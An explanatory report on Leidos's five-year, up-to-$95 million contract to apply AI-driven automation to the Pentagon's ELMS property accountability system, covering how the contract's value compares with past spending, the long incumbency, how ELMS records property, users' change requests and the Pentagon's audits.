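# Leidos's $95 million contract to bring AI to the Pentagon's property system

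## What the contract buys and what it pays

On 22 October 2026 the contractor Leidos announced, in *Leidos bringing AI advances to Pentagon logistics system*, a new five-year contract worth up to $95 million to keep supporting the Enterprise Logistics Management System (ELMS) and to apply artificial intelligence to the work. More than 50 US government agencies use ELMS to keep the official record of property they hold, from the day an item arrives until they dispose of it. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) runs the system. Until 2025 ELMS was called the Defense Property Accountability System (DPAS), and older contract records use that name.

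Leidos, based in Reston, Virginia, does mostly government work, from air traffic systems to military software. Its customer is the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which administers ELMS. DLA is mainly a supplier. *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025) lists fuel, food, spare parts and medical supplies among the things it provides to troops. DLA has a staff of about 25,000, according to its *What DLA Offers*, and it reported $55.4 billion in obligations, or legally committed spending, for fiscal 2025. Spread evenly over its term, the ELMS contract would come to about 0.03% of that each year. Despite the word "logistics" in its name, ELMS is a ledger and does not command supplies or weapons.

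### What Leidos promised

Only one sentence of the short release describes the work. Leidos "will apply AI-driven automation, cloud, and modern software development practices" to speed up software delivery, streamline processes and support secure, reliable ELMS operations. The company also says the system contains more than 80 million items worth over $140 billion, mentions its corporate strategy, and includes a senior vice president's remark that logistics wins wars.

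Only one of those tools is AI. Cloud means running the software on shared, remotely managed computers, and "modern software development practices" usually means small, frequent, automatically tested releases instead of a few big ones. A contractor could do much of both without AI.

The aims are harder to pin down. "Software delivery" means getting a change from request to working code. Leidos's programmers would use AI that speeds this up, and a property clerk at an air base would notice only that a fix came sooner. "Streamline processes" might mean more of the same, or it might mean that software takes over part of the clerk's job, such as checking records or filling them in, which would be a very different purchase with different risks. Leidos writes in its opening line that AI will "streamline and accelerate" the asset management system, which sounds like help for the clerk, but the more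 detailed sentence sounds like help for the programmers. The second reading is probably safer, since faster software delivery is the only aim specific enough to picture. The link Leidos attaches to the phrase about AI doesn't help, because it leads to a page on a different project, the company's work with the firm Rune on logistics for military operations in the Indo-Pacific.

Leidos does not name an AI model or supplier. It also does not say what tasks the AI will perform or how much of the $95 million will go to AI. It gives no target, such as fewer days for a typical software change or fewer errors in the records, that anyone could later use to check its promise. It is unclear whether DLA asked for AI or Leidos offered it. Leidos writes that better performance "is expected to have direct benefits for military readiness", but does not say who expects this or how a faster property system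 would produce those benefits.

Such language is fairly normal in contract announcements. *Leidos enhancing information sharing decision making across US security agencies*, a Leidos release carried by ASDNews in February 2026, covers a $142 million job for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT. There too, Leidos offers "AI-driven" capabilities to help "streamline operations". Leidos seems to reuse these phrases from contract to contract, so they provide little information about ELMS in particular.

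Leidos can be more precise when it has results to report. Jamison (2026), in *Leidos Lands $875M Navy Enterprise Network Support Contract*, reported that the company had used automation to deliver patches (software fixes) to the Navy's network devices 93% faster and to speed up patching across the enterprise by 94%. Those figures came with an extension of existing work. Work on ELMS has also been under way for two decades, but Leidos published no comparable figure for it.

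### How the money works

Leidos calls the $95 million the "total potential contract value". Following a federal IT purchase from the beginning shows how far that is from guaranteed revenue.

An agency that expects to need a lot of IT work but can't yet specify it usually starts with an umbrella contract, signing a master agreement with each firm in a pool it has chosen. The government uses this form, officially called "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity", when it doesn't know the quantity or timing in advance (Federal Compass, *DLA J6 ENTERPRISE TECHNOLOGY SERVICES 2.0 IDIQ AWARD*). DLA's umbrella contract for IT is J6 Enterprise Technology Services, or JETS. *Leidos wins Defense Logistics Agency JETS program contract* (Iriarte, 2017) put the original at an estimated $6 billion if DLA used every option. DLA chose 85 companies for its successor, JETS 2.0, after receiving 259 offers (Edwards,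 2024, *DLA Awards 85 Spots on $12B JETS 2.0 IT Services Contract*). JETS 2.0 has a five-year base term, one five-year option and a ceiling of $11.9 billion.

That ceiling covers the whole pool, but award databases tend to print it beside each member. The official notice *DLA J6 Enterprise Technology Services (JETS) 2.0* (2024) lists a total contract value of $11,930,670,027.57 for one company in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Adding up 85 such notices would wrongly suggest that DLA had spent about $1 trillion. HigherGov's *Defense Logistics Agency J6 Enterprise Technology Services II (DLA JETS II)* puts the amount obligated through JETS 2.0 by December 2025 at about $108.9 million, under 1% of the ceiling.

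Work starts only when the agency has a specific job. The agency then lets firms in the pool compete and places a task order, which some records call a delivery order, with the winner. The order has its own potential value, which is the most it can pay if the government uses every option. An option year is an extra year of work that the government may choose to order. The Department of War's *Contracts for Sept. 10, 2026* (2026) lists, for example, a DLA contract for combat helmet pads with one base year and four option years. DLA was then exercising the fourth option, at an estimated $15.6 million, and had needed a separate decision for each earlier year.

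An obligation is the government's legal commitment to spend money, and obligations can lag far behind a contract's headline value. The same day's notice lists an $85 million Air Force research contract for Peerless Technologies that began with $75,000 for a first task order. Some potential value goes unused, as with a helpdesk order under the original JETS that finished with $4.9 million left, according to HigherGov's *SP470917D0009-SP470923F0004*.

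Like the helmet pad contract, the ELMS contract has a base year and four option years, which would run through August 2031. DLA has bought one year and can buy four more. If each year costs the same, which Leidos doesn't state, the year DLA has bought is worth about $19 million.

### The order before this one

The best check on the $95 million is what DLA was paying before. Leidos's previous order for the same system began on 1 September 2023 and could run until 31 August 2026. HigherGov, a data company that republishes federal contract records under their order numbers, lists it as *SP470917D0018-SP470923F0062*.

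The order's potential value started at $116.8 million. Amendments had raised it to $144.6 million by January 2025 and to $158.8 million by November 2025, 36% above the starting figure. DLA had obligated much less, $41.2 million by January and $55.4 million by November. With less than a year left to run, the order had used about 35% of its potential value.

Leidos's invoices for 2024 total $19,545,861, for the equivalent of 89.5 full-time staff at a blended rate of $104.94 an hour. That rate is an average across everyone on the job, from helpdesk staff to senior engineers, and such rates normally include overheads and profit as well as wages. HigherGov estimates the workforce at 294 people, more than three times as many. Its estimate appears to be based on the contract's ceiling, and if so, potential value is a badly misleading guide to staffing.

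The table puts the old order and the new contract on a yearly footing.

| Measure | Total | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old order, potential value in November 2025 | $158.8 million over 3 years | $52.9 million |
| Old order, money obligated for the first two years | $41.2 million | $20.6 million |
| Old order, invoiced for 2024 | $19.5 million | $19.5 million |
| New contract, potential value | $95 million over 5 years | $19.0 million |

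The new contract's ceiling is nearly two-thirds lower than the old one's, but DLA never spent up to the old ceiling. The new contract's $19 million a year is close to what DLA was actually paying, which suggests that the agency is buying continued support for an existing system from a team of roughly the same size, with AI as one of the team's tools, rather than $95 million of AI. DLA has spent far less on contracts for AI alone. Bohan (2024), in *DLA awards AI contracts to close out Hackathon*, reported three such contracts, to Accenture, Knexus and Scale AI, worth $3.5 million in total.

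This comparison is limited evidence because it sets the new order's ceiling against what DLA actually spent on the old one. If DLA used only 35% of the new ceiling, as it did with the old one, spending would fall to under $7 million a year. That would mean drastically less work, so DLA probably set the new ceiling much closer to what it expects to pay. The scope may also have changed between the two orders, but no statement of work for the new one is public. Even if total spending stays flat, what it pays for could change a lot. Leidos could employ fewer people, spend the difference on AI tools, and charge the same amount.

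There is a weak hint in that direction, because labour gets more expensive over time and the contract runs to 2031. If hourly rates rose by 3% a year from their 2024 level (an illustrative assumption), $19 million in the middle of the contract would pay for about 76 full-time staff, compared with about 90 under the 2024 bill. So either DLA expects Leidos to do the job with fewer hours, or some work has gone elsewhere, or both parties expect to raise the ceiling partway through, as they did last time. The last explanation seems at least as plausible as the others.

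Who would gain from any savings depends on how the contract is priced. The old order was fixed-price, so DLA paid an agreed sum however many hours the work took. The new contract's pricing terms are not public. If it is also fixed-price and AI lets Leidos do the work in less time, the company keeps the savings until the next negotiation, unless DLA bargained for a lower price at the start. If it pays by the hour, DLA would save at once, but Leidos would have much less reason to automate.

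### When the work began, and who else bid

Leidos says the contract lasts five years and ends in August 2031, which implies that it started around 1 September 2026. That start date fits the previous order, which could not run past 31 August 2026. It also fits a small DPAS order, for $386,077, which Govly's *Leidos Awarded Administrative Delivery Order under Existing Contract* lists as running from 1 March to 31 August 2026. If so, the team had been working under the new terms for just over seven weeks when Leidos (2026) announced the contract on 22 October.

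This remains an inference because no government record of the award has surfaced. The Pentagon publishes a daily notice of its larger contracts, but neither the Department of War's *Contracts for Sept. 2, 2026* (2026) nor its notice for 10 September includes a Leidos award for ELMS, though both include other DLA awards. These notices cover only two days of a possible two months, so the omission proves very little. The Pentagon also withholds its contract data from public databases for 90 days, so an order signed on 1 September would not appear there until the end of November.

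The missing record would also show which umbrella contract the work falls under. Leidos calls the award a contract, but like its predecessor it is very probably a task order. The same GovCon Wire article that announced the 85 winners of JETS 2.0 lists Leidos among them, and JETS 2.0 can take orders until October 2034, which suits a job that lasts until 2031. The original JETS could still be the umbrella contract, however. DLA extended the ordering period of at least one firm in that pool from January 2023 to 3 January 2027, according to HigherGov's *SP470917D0041*, and the limit there for a single order is $499 million, well above $95 million. The small order of March 2026 also came under an umbrella contract that Leidos already held, apparently the original JETS.

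The 2023 order almost certainly did not draw the 117 bids that HigherGov lists for it. HigherGov's *SP470917D0015-SP470918F0012* gives the same number for an $11.3 million order that DLA gave to another company, Amyx, in December 2017 for unrelated work, and two different jobs almost six years apart would hardly draw exactly 117 bids each. The figure probably counts the firms that tried to join the original JETS pool, and the database repeats it for orders placed under the pool. Similarly, Federal Compass lists 259 offers for a single JETS 2.0 member, Peraton, which is the number DLA received for the whole umbrella. If the new ELMS order is eventually listed with 259 bids, that will be good evidence that it belongs to JETS 2.0, but it won't show how many firms competed for ELMS.

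A separate DPAS support order, held by TekSynap from 2020 to 2023, drew one bid, according to HigherGov's *SP470917D0017-SP470920F0076*. HigherGov labels it the predecessor of Leidos's 2023 order, but that must be a mismatch, because the TekSynap order was worth $4.6 million and employed about eight people, and HigherGov lists a different successor on TekSynap's own page. Still, it shows that an order for work on this system could attract only one bidder even when it was nominally open to a large pool of firms. The number of firms that competed with Leidos in 2023 or in 2026 is unknown.

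### Twenty-one years with one supplier

Leidos claims to have supported ELMS and DPAS for more than 21 years, which puts the start in 2005 or earlier. The company has been called Leidos only since 2013, so the count must include work under an earlier name or by a business it later bought. Public records cover the later part of this period. Leidos had won a place in the JETS pool by early 2017, where it had to compete for each order. It won the large DPAS order in 2023 and was still the supplier when the system changed its name. The old DPAS support site lists Leidos as the "central design activity", the body that designs and maintains the software, working from Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania. The ELMS site describes the same role in the same town in nearly the same words.

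There is a decent case for keeping Leidos. More than 50 agencies depend on the system for records they are legally answerable for, and a botched handover could damage those records in ways that take years to find. The people who built an old system hold much of the knowledge of why it behaves as it does. A new contractor would spend its first year learning the system at the government's expense, and would probably try to hire the same engineers in Mechanicsburg. Someone also has to judge whether an AI-written change will break an obscure rule that one agency relies on, and a team that has worked on the code for two decades can do that better than a newcomer.

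The case against begins from the same fact. If only Leidos understands the system, DLA has little to compare its prices with, and rivals who expect to lose won't spend money on a bid. A long incumbent also has less reason to make the system easy for someone else to take over. Vague promises fit this picture rather well: a firm fighting off strong competitors would have reason to put targets in its offer, whereas a firm renewing for the fifth or sixth time can write "streamline processes". (It may have put targets in its offer and left them out of the release. Nobody outside can tell.)

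The umbrella system is supposed to address the problem by making companies in the pool compete for every order, but formal competition guarantees them only the chance to bid. The Pentagon's notice for 10 September, for example, includes a contract worth up to $990 million for Ernst & Young to audit the department's accounts. The department describes it as a competitive acquisition for which it received one quote.

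Rivals' protests also have limits. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that rules on bid disputes, decided a similar question about another DLA system, the Defense Agencies Initiative, which handles budgets and accounting. Bloomberg Law's *Defense Logistics Agency Can Advance Software App Procurement* (2026) reports that Information Technology Strategies had argued that DLA's staffing requirements for work on the system's software unfairly favoured the incumbent, CACI. The office disagreed, because DLA had given a rational explanation and had shown that the requirements reasonably related to its needs. By that standard, an agency may ask for things the incumbent happens to have, provided it needs them. That seems fair as law, but it also means that an incumbent can keep its advantage even in a properly run competition.

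The number of firms that bid for the ELMS order, how their prices compared, and what rights DLA holds over the source code all matter a great deal, but none of this information is public. DLA does have a yearly option. If work began on 1 September 2026, the agency must decide by about the end of August 2027 whether to buy a second year. Threatening to leave gives DLA leverage only if another firm could take over, but the deadline is still a natural time for DLA to ask Leidos what the AI has done.

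## How ELMS keeps track of property

Any AI Leidos brings to ELMS will work on or around the accountable property record, the official entry for something the government owns, such as a forklift at an air base. Each record covers what the item is, where it is, what it cost and who is responsible for it. An agency must keep these records in an official system called an accountable property system of record.

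### Why an agency needs one

The Department of Defense's *Accountability and Management of DoD Equipment and Other Accountable Property* (2017) sets the main rules. Every part of the Pentagon must keep a record of any equipment that cost $5,000 or more per unit. Some things need a record whatever they cost, including classified or sensitive items and government-furnished property, which the government owns but a contractor holds and uses. A cheap laptop with personal data on it needs only a simpler record, which an agency can keep in ELMS or another system.

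Property staff use ELMS records to find items and work out who had them last. Accountants use the same records as a sub-ledger, a detailed list whose totals feed an agency's main accounts. If a base forgets to record a $2 million machine, the agency's balance sheet is wrong by $2 million, even if the machine is safe in its hangar. If the base lends the machine to another agency, only the owner may report it in the accounts, because otherwise the Pentagon would count it twice.

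Each military service or agency has to set up a property system that meets the Pentagon's criteria, such as keeping a full log of transactions that auditors can follow. ELMS is a ready-made system that meets them, but the Pentagon doesn't require everyone to use it. Some agencies make it compulsory for their own staff. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), for example, requires its staff to account for all its property in DPAS. A separate Department of Defense instruction requires agencies to record the software they use internally in an approved system of record too.

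DLA runs the software, but each agency is responsible for its own records. It appoints accountable property officers in writing to keep them. These officers appoint custodians, who sign for the property in a particular area, such as a workshop. So if Leidos's AI ever changes an Air Force record, the Air Force will be responsible for that record, rather than DLA or Leidos.

### The six modules

The Defense Logistics Agency divides ELMS into six modules.

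| Module | What staff do in it |
| --- | --- |
| Property accountability | Record property from receipt to disposal, take inventories, produce figures for the accounts |
| Maintenance and utilization | Plan and record repairs, dispatch vehicles, log how much use equipment gets |
| Warehouse management | Issue equipment to people and units, take it back, manage stock and kits |
| Materiel management | Handle requisitions, contracts, goods in transit and the accounting for supplies |
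| Force systems management | Set how much equipment each unit may hold |
| Small arms and light weapons registry | Track weapons by serial number, including in transit, and report on them |

ELMS is mostly a ledger, but its force systems management function also helps determine which supplies to order. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Property Accountability System (DPAS)* (2019), a budget document, describes how this was to work for the Air Force. Planners would define a standard allowance for each type of unit, and each unit would add its own details. The software would then calculate how much the unit was entitled to, compare that with what it had, and list what to requisition. For example, if a unit was allowed 12 radios and had nine, the software would list three to requisition. It would also list three if the unit had all 12 but three were missing from the records, so the unit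 might order radios it already owned.

The ELMS warehouse module is for organisations that keep and issue their own equipment, such as a unit that hands out cold-weather clothing and collects it in spring. It is separate from DLA's Warehouse Management System, an SAP product that runs DLA's own distribution centres and replaced the Distribution Standard System. Edwards (2026) reported in *C5MI Achieves DLA WMS Full Operational Capability* that the contractor C5MI had finished installing the SAP system at all 113 DLA sites worldwide after six years' work. A radio could leave a DLA depot through the SAP system and enter ELMS only when the unit that ordered it records its arrival. Leidos's announcement covers only ELMS, so it is not evidence of AI in DLA's depots.

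### One forklift, from purchase to disposal

Suppose an air base buys a forklift for $40,000. The steps in this example come from ELMS Support's *Knowledge Base*, which answers users' questions, and its *By Business*, which lists functions. The deadlines come from the 2017 Department of Defense instruction.

The forklift first needs a catalogue entry. ELMS keeps one stock number per type of item, so all forklifts of the same model share an entry. It lists their description (256 characters at most), part numbers, hazards and any need to demilitarise them (make them useless for military purposes) before disposal. The person who adds the entry also chooses a one-letter accounting code. N is for non-expendable property such as a forklift, X is for things people use up, and D is for durable things that don't need a place in the property book.

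ELMS links to FEDLOG, a reference version of the federal supply catalogue, which saves some typing. But outside data can also cause faults. ELMS Support (2024) recorded one in which users couldn't catalogue an item if the manufacturer's name, which came from another system, contained a special character. Leidos fixed this by checking incoming catalogue data and cleaning it where necessary.

While the forklift is on order, ELMS can list it as "due in". In 2019 the Defense Logistics Agency planned to create such entries automatically from the contract number, quantity and price in Electronic Document Access, the Pentagon's archive of contract documents. ELMS would match the entries to the delivery data that suppliers enter in Wide Area Workflow, the Pentagon's electronic invoicing suite.

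When a forklift arrives at a base, a property clerk opens the receiving process in ELMS and fills in a series of tabs with details such as the serial number, cost and location. Some of the data can come from Wide Area Workflow, and the clerk can attach the invoice, the warranty or a photograph. The base is accountable for the forklift from receipt and has seven working days to post the completed transaction.

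The forklift should also have a unique item identifier, a code that no other item shares. If the manufacturer hasn't supplied one, ELMS can generate a provisional code and report it to the Pentagon's central registry of identifiers, where it becomes permanent. (This registry covers all kinds of equipment and is separate from the weapons registry in ELMS.) The property officer assigns the forklift to a custodian, who signs for it.

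The $40,000 forklift stays on the books at its original cost. The Pentagon depreciates an item, spreading its cost over its useful life, only if the cost is above a threshold. DCMA, the department's contract management agency, puts that threshold at $1 million for most Air Force and Navy equipment and $250,000 for most other equipment. For an item above the threshold, someone has to find the record in ELMS and activate depreciation. ELMS then calculates the monthly charge and sends the figures to the agency's accounting system.

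Before mechanics can use ELMS to manage the forklift's upkeep, a property administrator has to assign the forklift to their shop. The officer in charge sets a schedule for preventive work, and a specialist opens a work order for each job and updates it. Staff can also record fuel consumption and hours of use. The shop uses the same asset record that the property clerk created, so nobody has to keep a second list. DLA's plans for 2020 included new interfaces that would report maintenance actions to Army systems.

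Staff have to check in person that property is still there at least once every three years, or every year if it is classified or sensitive. A member of staff first generates an inventory for one custodian or location, and ELMS gives an error if another inventory for the same place is still open. The person doing the count then walks round with a handheld scanner, which shows what they have found, what remains and what has moved. After they upload the results, ELMS produces a reconciliation report, and staff have to resolve each item that was missing or turned up unexpectedly.

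The required accuracy is 98%, or 100% for classified or sensitive property. In a unit with 5,000 ordinary items, 98% would allow about 100 discrepancies. If a mechanic who isn't responsible for a forklift services it and documents the job, the property officer may count that as a sighting, so the inventory team can concentrate on items that have no such record.

Suppose the base lends the forklift to a contractor. Staff first set up an address for the borrower, using the code that identifies the company, then record the loan. The base remains accountable for the forklift, and ELMS blocks any transfer or disposal while it is on loan. If the contractor finishes one contract and starts another, staff can reassign the forklift to the new one without bringing it back first.

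Moving the forklift permanently to another base involves an approval. A custodian may be able to propose the transfer but not approve it. In that case, the record goes into a table of pending transactions until a property officer or administrator completes the transfer. Nobody can perform another action on the forklift while it is in that table. This stops two people from transferring the same forklift, but a forgotten approval can leave the record stuck. The sending base stays accountable for the forklift during shipment, until the recipient formally acknowledges receipt. If the other base is only storing the forklift, the sending base remains accountable for it.

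If an inventory team can't find a forklift, staff can mark it as a suspected loss. They then can't transfer or dispose of it until someone updates its record. The record still exists, but it may not appear on the search screens for those actions. Meanwhile, the property officer looks into who was at fault and, if necessary, handles an investigation into whether anyone should pay.

Eventually the base declares the forklift excess and sends it to DLA Disposition Services, the part of DLA that handles unwanted military property. ELMS exchanges data with that organisation's system, DAISY. When disposal staff process the forklift there, ELMS automatically records the disposal, and accountability passes from the base to DLA.

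Most of the checks in ELMS concern permission. The system checks whether a user has the right role, whether a loan is still open, and whether another transaction is pending. Users must complete training before they get a role, and ELMS suspends an account after 60 days without a login and deletes it after 180. But it can't confirm that the forklift is in Building 12 until someone scans it there.

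### How ELMS exchanges records with other systems

A system of record has to exchange standard messages, such as those in the Defense Logistics Management Standards, with the Pentagon's supply systems. These standards set the layout and codes for each kind of message, such as a shipping notice or a receipt, so that the receiving computer can file the contents without anyone retyping them. A shipment record, for example, needs the item's name, quantity and value, and identifiers such as its stock number and serial number.

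The benefit of a common format grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, each of which could otherwise need its own translation. With a common format, ten translations are enough, because each system only has to translate between its own format and the common one.

ELMS can accept a record but still not pass it on to Unique Item Tracking (UIT), a Pentagon programme that follows certain items individually. According to ELMS Support, an administrator has to switch on the interface for "UIT reporting", and the item must have the right type of stock number, a reportable code of "A", a loan code of "G" and a stock item code of "A" or "J". An item with one wrong letter could apparently stay in ELMS for years without reaching the programme. Mistakes like this look suitable for automated checking, although a few lines of ordinary code could probably catch them without AI.

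Auditors care most about the link to the accounts. ELMS sends accounting systems the transactions that affect an agency's finances, and the agency has to reconcile its property records with its accounts at least at the end of each fiscal year. Work in ELMS can largely stop around that date. In 2025, all Navy users except a few administrators were due to lose access to the property module from the afternoon of 29 September until the morning of 3 October, according to a notice on ELMS Support's *Central Design Activity*.

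ELMS also takes data about buildings and land from the Pentagon's registry of real property. ELMS Support doesn't list an interface with Advana, the platform on which the Pentagon pools data from many systems for analysis. Regularly copying the property records to Advana would be an obvious step, and it would let analysts try out AI without touching the live system.

### From DPAS to ELMS

ELMS, formerly called DPAS, gradually expanded beyond property accounting. By March 2019 it also handled maintenance and warehouse functions, and the Defense Logistics Agency described a policy of moving older systems' work into it so that the Pentagon could shut them down. Version 7 was to add the Air Force allowances. Version 8 was to produce accounting entries for equipment in warehouses and help the Army issue new equipment to its units. The development budget was small, at $2.8 million for fiscal 2018,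 $1.7 million for 2019 and a requested $3.7 million for 2020. Leidos built version 7 in Camp Hill, Pennsylvania, a few miles from Mechanicsburg.

Each system that DPAS absorbed presumably brought its own data and conventions. This is one reason to expect the software to contain odd rules that matter to only one service, and to be careful when a person or an AI proposes to tidy them up.

Leidos formally requested the new name, which may also have been its idea. In DPAS Support's *DPAS Rebranding to ELMS* (2024), a system change request dated 4 October 2024, the company argued that people associated DPAS with property accounting although it now did much more, and that users outside the Pentagon would prefer a name without "Defense" in it. Leidos put the number of users at 27,000. The DPAS Program Management Office (2025) gave similar reasons when it announced the change, which it planned to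 complete with a software release on 16 May 2025. Leidos stood to benefit from the change, since a system that appeals to civilian agencies can bring in more users to support, but the old name had become misleading.

DLA's programme office for ELMS is part of a unit called Logistics Catalog and Data Solutions. According to ELMS Support, the unit also manages DLA's map catalogue, a system for hazardous materials, and the Federal Logistics Information System, the family of systems behind the federal supply catalogue. ELMS depends on the supply catalogue, so having one unit manage both ought to make catalogue problems easier to fix.

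The programme's sponsor is outside DLA, in the Equipment Office under the Assistant Secretary of Defense responsible for sustainment and logistics. That office helps the department comply with property laws and rules, including by preparing for audits. According to ELMS Support's *By Industry*, Leidos's staff in Mechanicsburg program the system, help agencies start using it, train users and run the call centre. Because its staff train users and take their calls, Leidos already has most of the evidence it would need to find out which tasks in ELMS cause the most trouble.

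### How much property is in ELMS

Published figures for the system's size differ widely. Leidos gives a single total, while ELMS Support gives separate figures for different kinds of property. The averages in the table are calculated by simple division.

| Source | Kind of property | Number | Value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leidos | All government property in ELMS | Over 80 million | Over $140 billion | $1,750 |
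| ELMS Support | Military equipment | Over 176,000 | About $447 billion | $2.5 million |
| ELMS Support | General, heritage and software assets | 2 billion | Over $43 billion | $21.50 |

The ELMS Support figures add up to about 25 times as many items as Leidos's, with three and a half times the total value. ELMS Support also lists about 5,000 buildings and other real property assets worth just over $5 million. That is around $1,000 each, which is hard to believe, so "million" may be a mistake for "billion".

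The gap is probably partly because ELMS Support's figures are older. Leidos published its figures in October 2026, while ELMS Support's are undated and appear beside some very old material, including a claim that the system is fully certified under DIACAP, a security scheme that the Pentagon began to replace in 2014. "Military equipment" is also an old category. The change log in the Department of Defense's financial rulebook, *DoD 7000.14-R*, includes a memorandum that eliminated the definition, and DCMA describes how the Pentagon merged the category into "general equipment". ELMS Support may have put the system's new name on old numbers. But the category still appears in the ELMS help material, so its use doesn't prove that the count is old.

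The $447 billion figure may have come from CAMS-ME, a system the Department of Defense planned in the mid-2000s to calculate and report the value of military equipment. According to the ELMS knowledge base, the project number in ELMS was formerly the "Program ID from CAMS". DPAS may therefore have taken over valuations for weapons programmes, and an average of $2.5 million per item would fit aircraft and armoured vehicles. No published document confirms this origin.

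Even without the military equipment, Leidos's figures would show only 4% as many items as ELMS Support's, but more than three times the value. Part of the difference in number could come from different ways of counting. ELMS can track items individually or in bulk, so a box of 10,000 identical bolts could count as one record or as 10,000 assets. ELMS Support's average of $21.50 per item suggests a count of individual cheap items, while Leidos may have counted records. That still wouldn't explain the difference in value, which might reflect new agencies, higher prices or a different method of valuation. Neither Leidos nor ELMS Support has published a definition that would explain the differences.

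Leidos's figures are the better guide to the present system because they have a date and come from the company that maintains the software, though they are still rough claims from a press release. The cost of using AI on the records depends heavily on which figures are right. If a tool cost one cent per record (an illustrative price), checking 80 million records once would cost $800,000, while checking 2 billion would cost $20 million, slightly more than the contract's average annual value.

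## Errors in property records and the Pentagon's audits

Checking millions of ELMS records is worth the money only if enough of them are wrong, but neither DLA nor Leidos has published an error rate. The best public evidence is ELMS Support's *System Change Requests*, a list of software changes requested by users' organisations. Four of these requests show different ways a record can go wrong. They have no filing dates, but all were probably filed in 2026, since a request with a lower number cites a data standard from February of that year.

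People who file requests are competing for programmers' time, so they have good reason to make the problem sound large. The requests are therefore useful evidence of how errors arise, but poor evidence of how common they are. All four have the status "New", so DLA may not have agreed to any of them yet.

### Four complaints from users

The Air Force makes its units buy computers, radios and printers from approved catalogues, but ELMS doesn't import those catalogues. If a new laptop isn't in ELMS when it arrives, the unit's equipment control officer has to submit a ticket requesting an entry. In request 02301, also on the list from ELMS Support, the Air Force blames this manual step for inaccurate inventory reports and for placeholder data such as a "$1.00" value. Presumably someone who needs to record the laptop that day enters a price the software will accept and never corrects it.

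A thousand $1,200 laptops recorded at $1 each would appear as $1,000 of property instead of $1.2 million. The error would hardly affect the balance sheet, because a laptop costs far less than the thresholds for depreciation, but it could matter more in daily work. A $6,000 radio recorded at $1 would be left out of any report that covers only items above $5,000, and an officer deciding how hard to look for a lost one would see a trivial loss. The Air Force wants ELMS to import the catalogues regularly, so that the right price is in the system before the item arrives.

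Request 02240 comes from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which uses the small-arms registry in ELMS. When a unit ships a rifle, the registry lists it as "in transit" until the shipment closes. SOCOM complains that many shipments don't close automatically and that its staff can't close them by hand. It doesn't explain why the shipments stay open, but the most likely cause seems to be a receipt message that is missing or doesn't match the shipment. The registry may therefore still list a rifle as in transit after it has reached an armoury.

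SOCOM then can't reconcile its weapons records, and staff have to file a helpdesk ticket to get a correction. If the police ask about a serial number, they may get an out-of-date answer. A stolen rifle would also look the same in the records as rifles that had arrived safely. SOCOM proposes letting registry managers close a shipment once they have confirmed its receipt and attached documents. Without that confirmation, a clerk clearing a backlog could record a real loss as a delivery.

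In request 02251, the Air Force describes uploading DLA's fuel data to ELMS by hand. If someone misses a file, a truck appears to have used less fuel than it did, and if someone uploads a file twice, the truck appears to have used more. A base that plans from those figures could ask for the wrong amount of money. The Air Force wants a daily feed from DLA Energy, DLA's fuel supplier, with a report of any failed transactions.

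It also proposes that ELMS remove duplicates, which it defines as entries with the same vehicle, date and quantity of fuel. But if a truck took exactly 20 gallons twice in one day, this rule would delete a genuine purchase. Giving each purchase its own transaction number would be safer.

The problem described in request 02243 could occur even if every record were correct. DLA's Law Enforcement Support Office passes surplus military property to police agencies under the 1033 program. The office warns that its staff can't see enough of past and current transfers and might therefore allocate too much. For example, if a sheriff asks for ten rifle sights and staff don't see that ten are already on their way to him, he could get 20 and another department might get none. The office doesn't report any cases of over-allocation.

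These four requests are for ordinary software: a catalogue import, a way to close shipments, a fuel feed and a search of past transfers. Their published text doesn't mention AI.

Sometimes the software's safeguards lead to errors. In request 02291, Air Force vehicle staff complain that they can't edit a warehouse stock number that was set up incorrectly, so users create another number for the same item. A planner could then look up one number, find no oil filters, and order more even though a full box is recorded under the other. Letting everyone edit stock numbers would cause other mistakes, so the staff ask for a special role with that power. In request 02249, Leidos asks for users to be able to change several locked catalogue fields, which its team currently has to update with scripts.

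### What auditors test

Users tend to notice an error when it interferes with their work, while auditors look for errors that could make the accounts misleading. For property, auditors test four main things.

| Test | What the auditor does | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Picks a record and looks for the item | One truck has two records |
| Completeness | Picks an item and looks for its record | Nobody entered a box of spare parts |
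| Value | Compares the recorded cost with invoices or other evidence | A $1,200 laptop has a value of $1 |
| Ownership | Checks papers that show whose item it is | A base lists a borrowed generator as its own |

Auditors need to check that recorded items are on the shelves and that everything on the shelves has a record. Someone who checks only the items on an ELMS list could find every one and still miss a pallet that isn't listed.

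The Army's records have listed large numbers of trucks that did not exist. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) describes how staff entering serial numbers for maintenance sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero, which caused the maintenance system to register the vehicle as a new one. This happened in Army systems, not in ELMS, but clerks enter serial numbers in ELMS too, so the same kind of mistake is possible there.

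An auditor can often detect a problem like this from a sample. If 5% of a warehouse's records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one bad record about 95% of the time. The auditor would then know that the records contained errors, but most of the bad records would still be in the system, and somebody else would have to find and correct them.

Auditors also care much more about expensive items than cheap ones. In request 02295, SOCOM asks ELMS to raise its threshold for capital equipment to $15 million from 1 October 2026, citing Pentagon guidance from May. SOCOM would then normally record anything cheaper as an expense at purchase, rather than as equipment on its balance sheet. A wrong price on a $2 million machine would have little effect on the reported value of SOCOM's equipment, but the people who find, repair or replace the machine would still need an accurate record.

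### Nine failed audits

At the end of an audit, the auditors give an opinion on the financial statements. A clean opinion means they consider the statements fair in all important respects. A qualified opinion means the statements are fair except for stated problems, an adverse opinion means they aren't fair, and a disclaimer means the auditors don't give an opinion, for instance because they couldn't get enough evidence (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

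Auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion on the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 financial statements because they couldn't get enough reliable evidence to tell whether the figures were right. People often describe this as failing the audit, but it doesn't mean that auditors found trillions of dollars missing.

In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its annual audit for the ninth year in a row. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), 14 of the 25 Pentagon bodies with their own financial statements passed, up from 11 a year earlier. Those 14 hold 56% of the department's assets. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, said this was the first time clean opinions had covered a majority.

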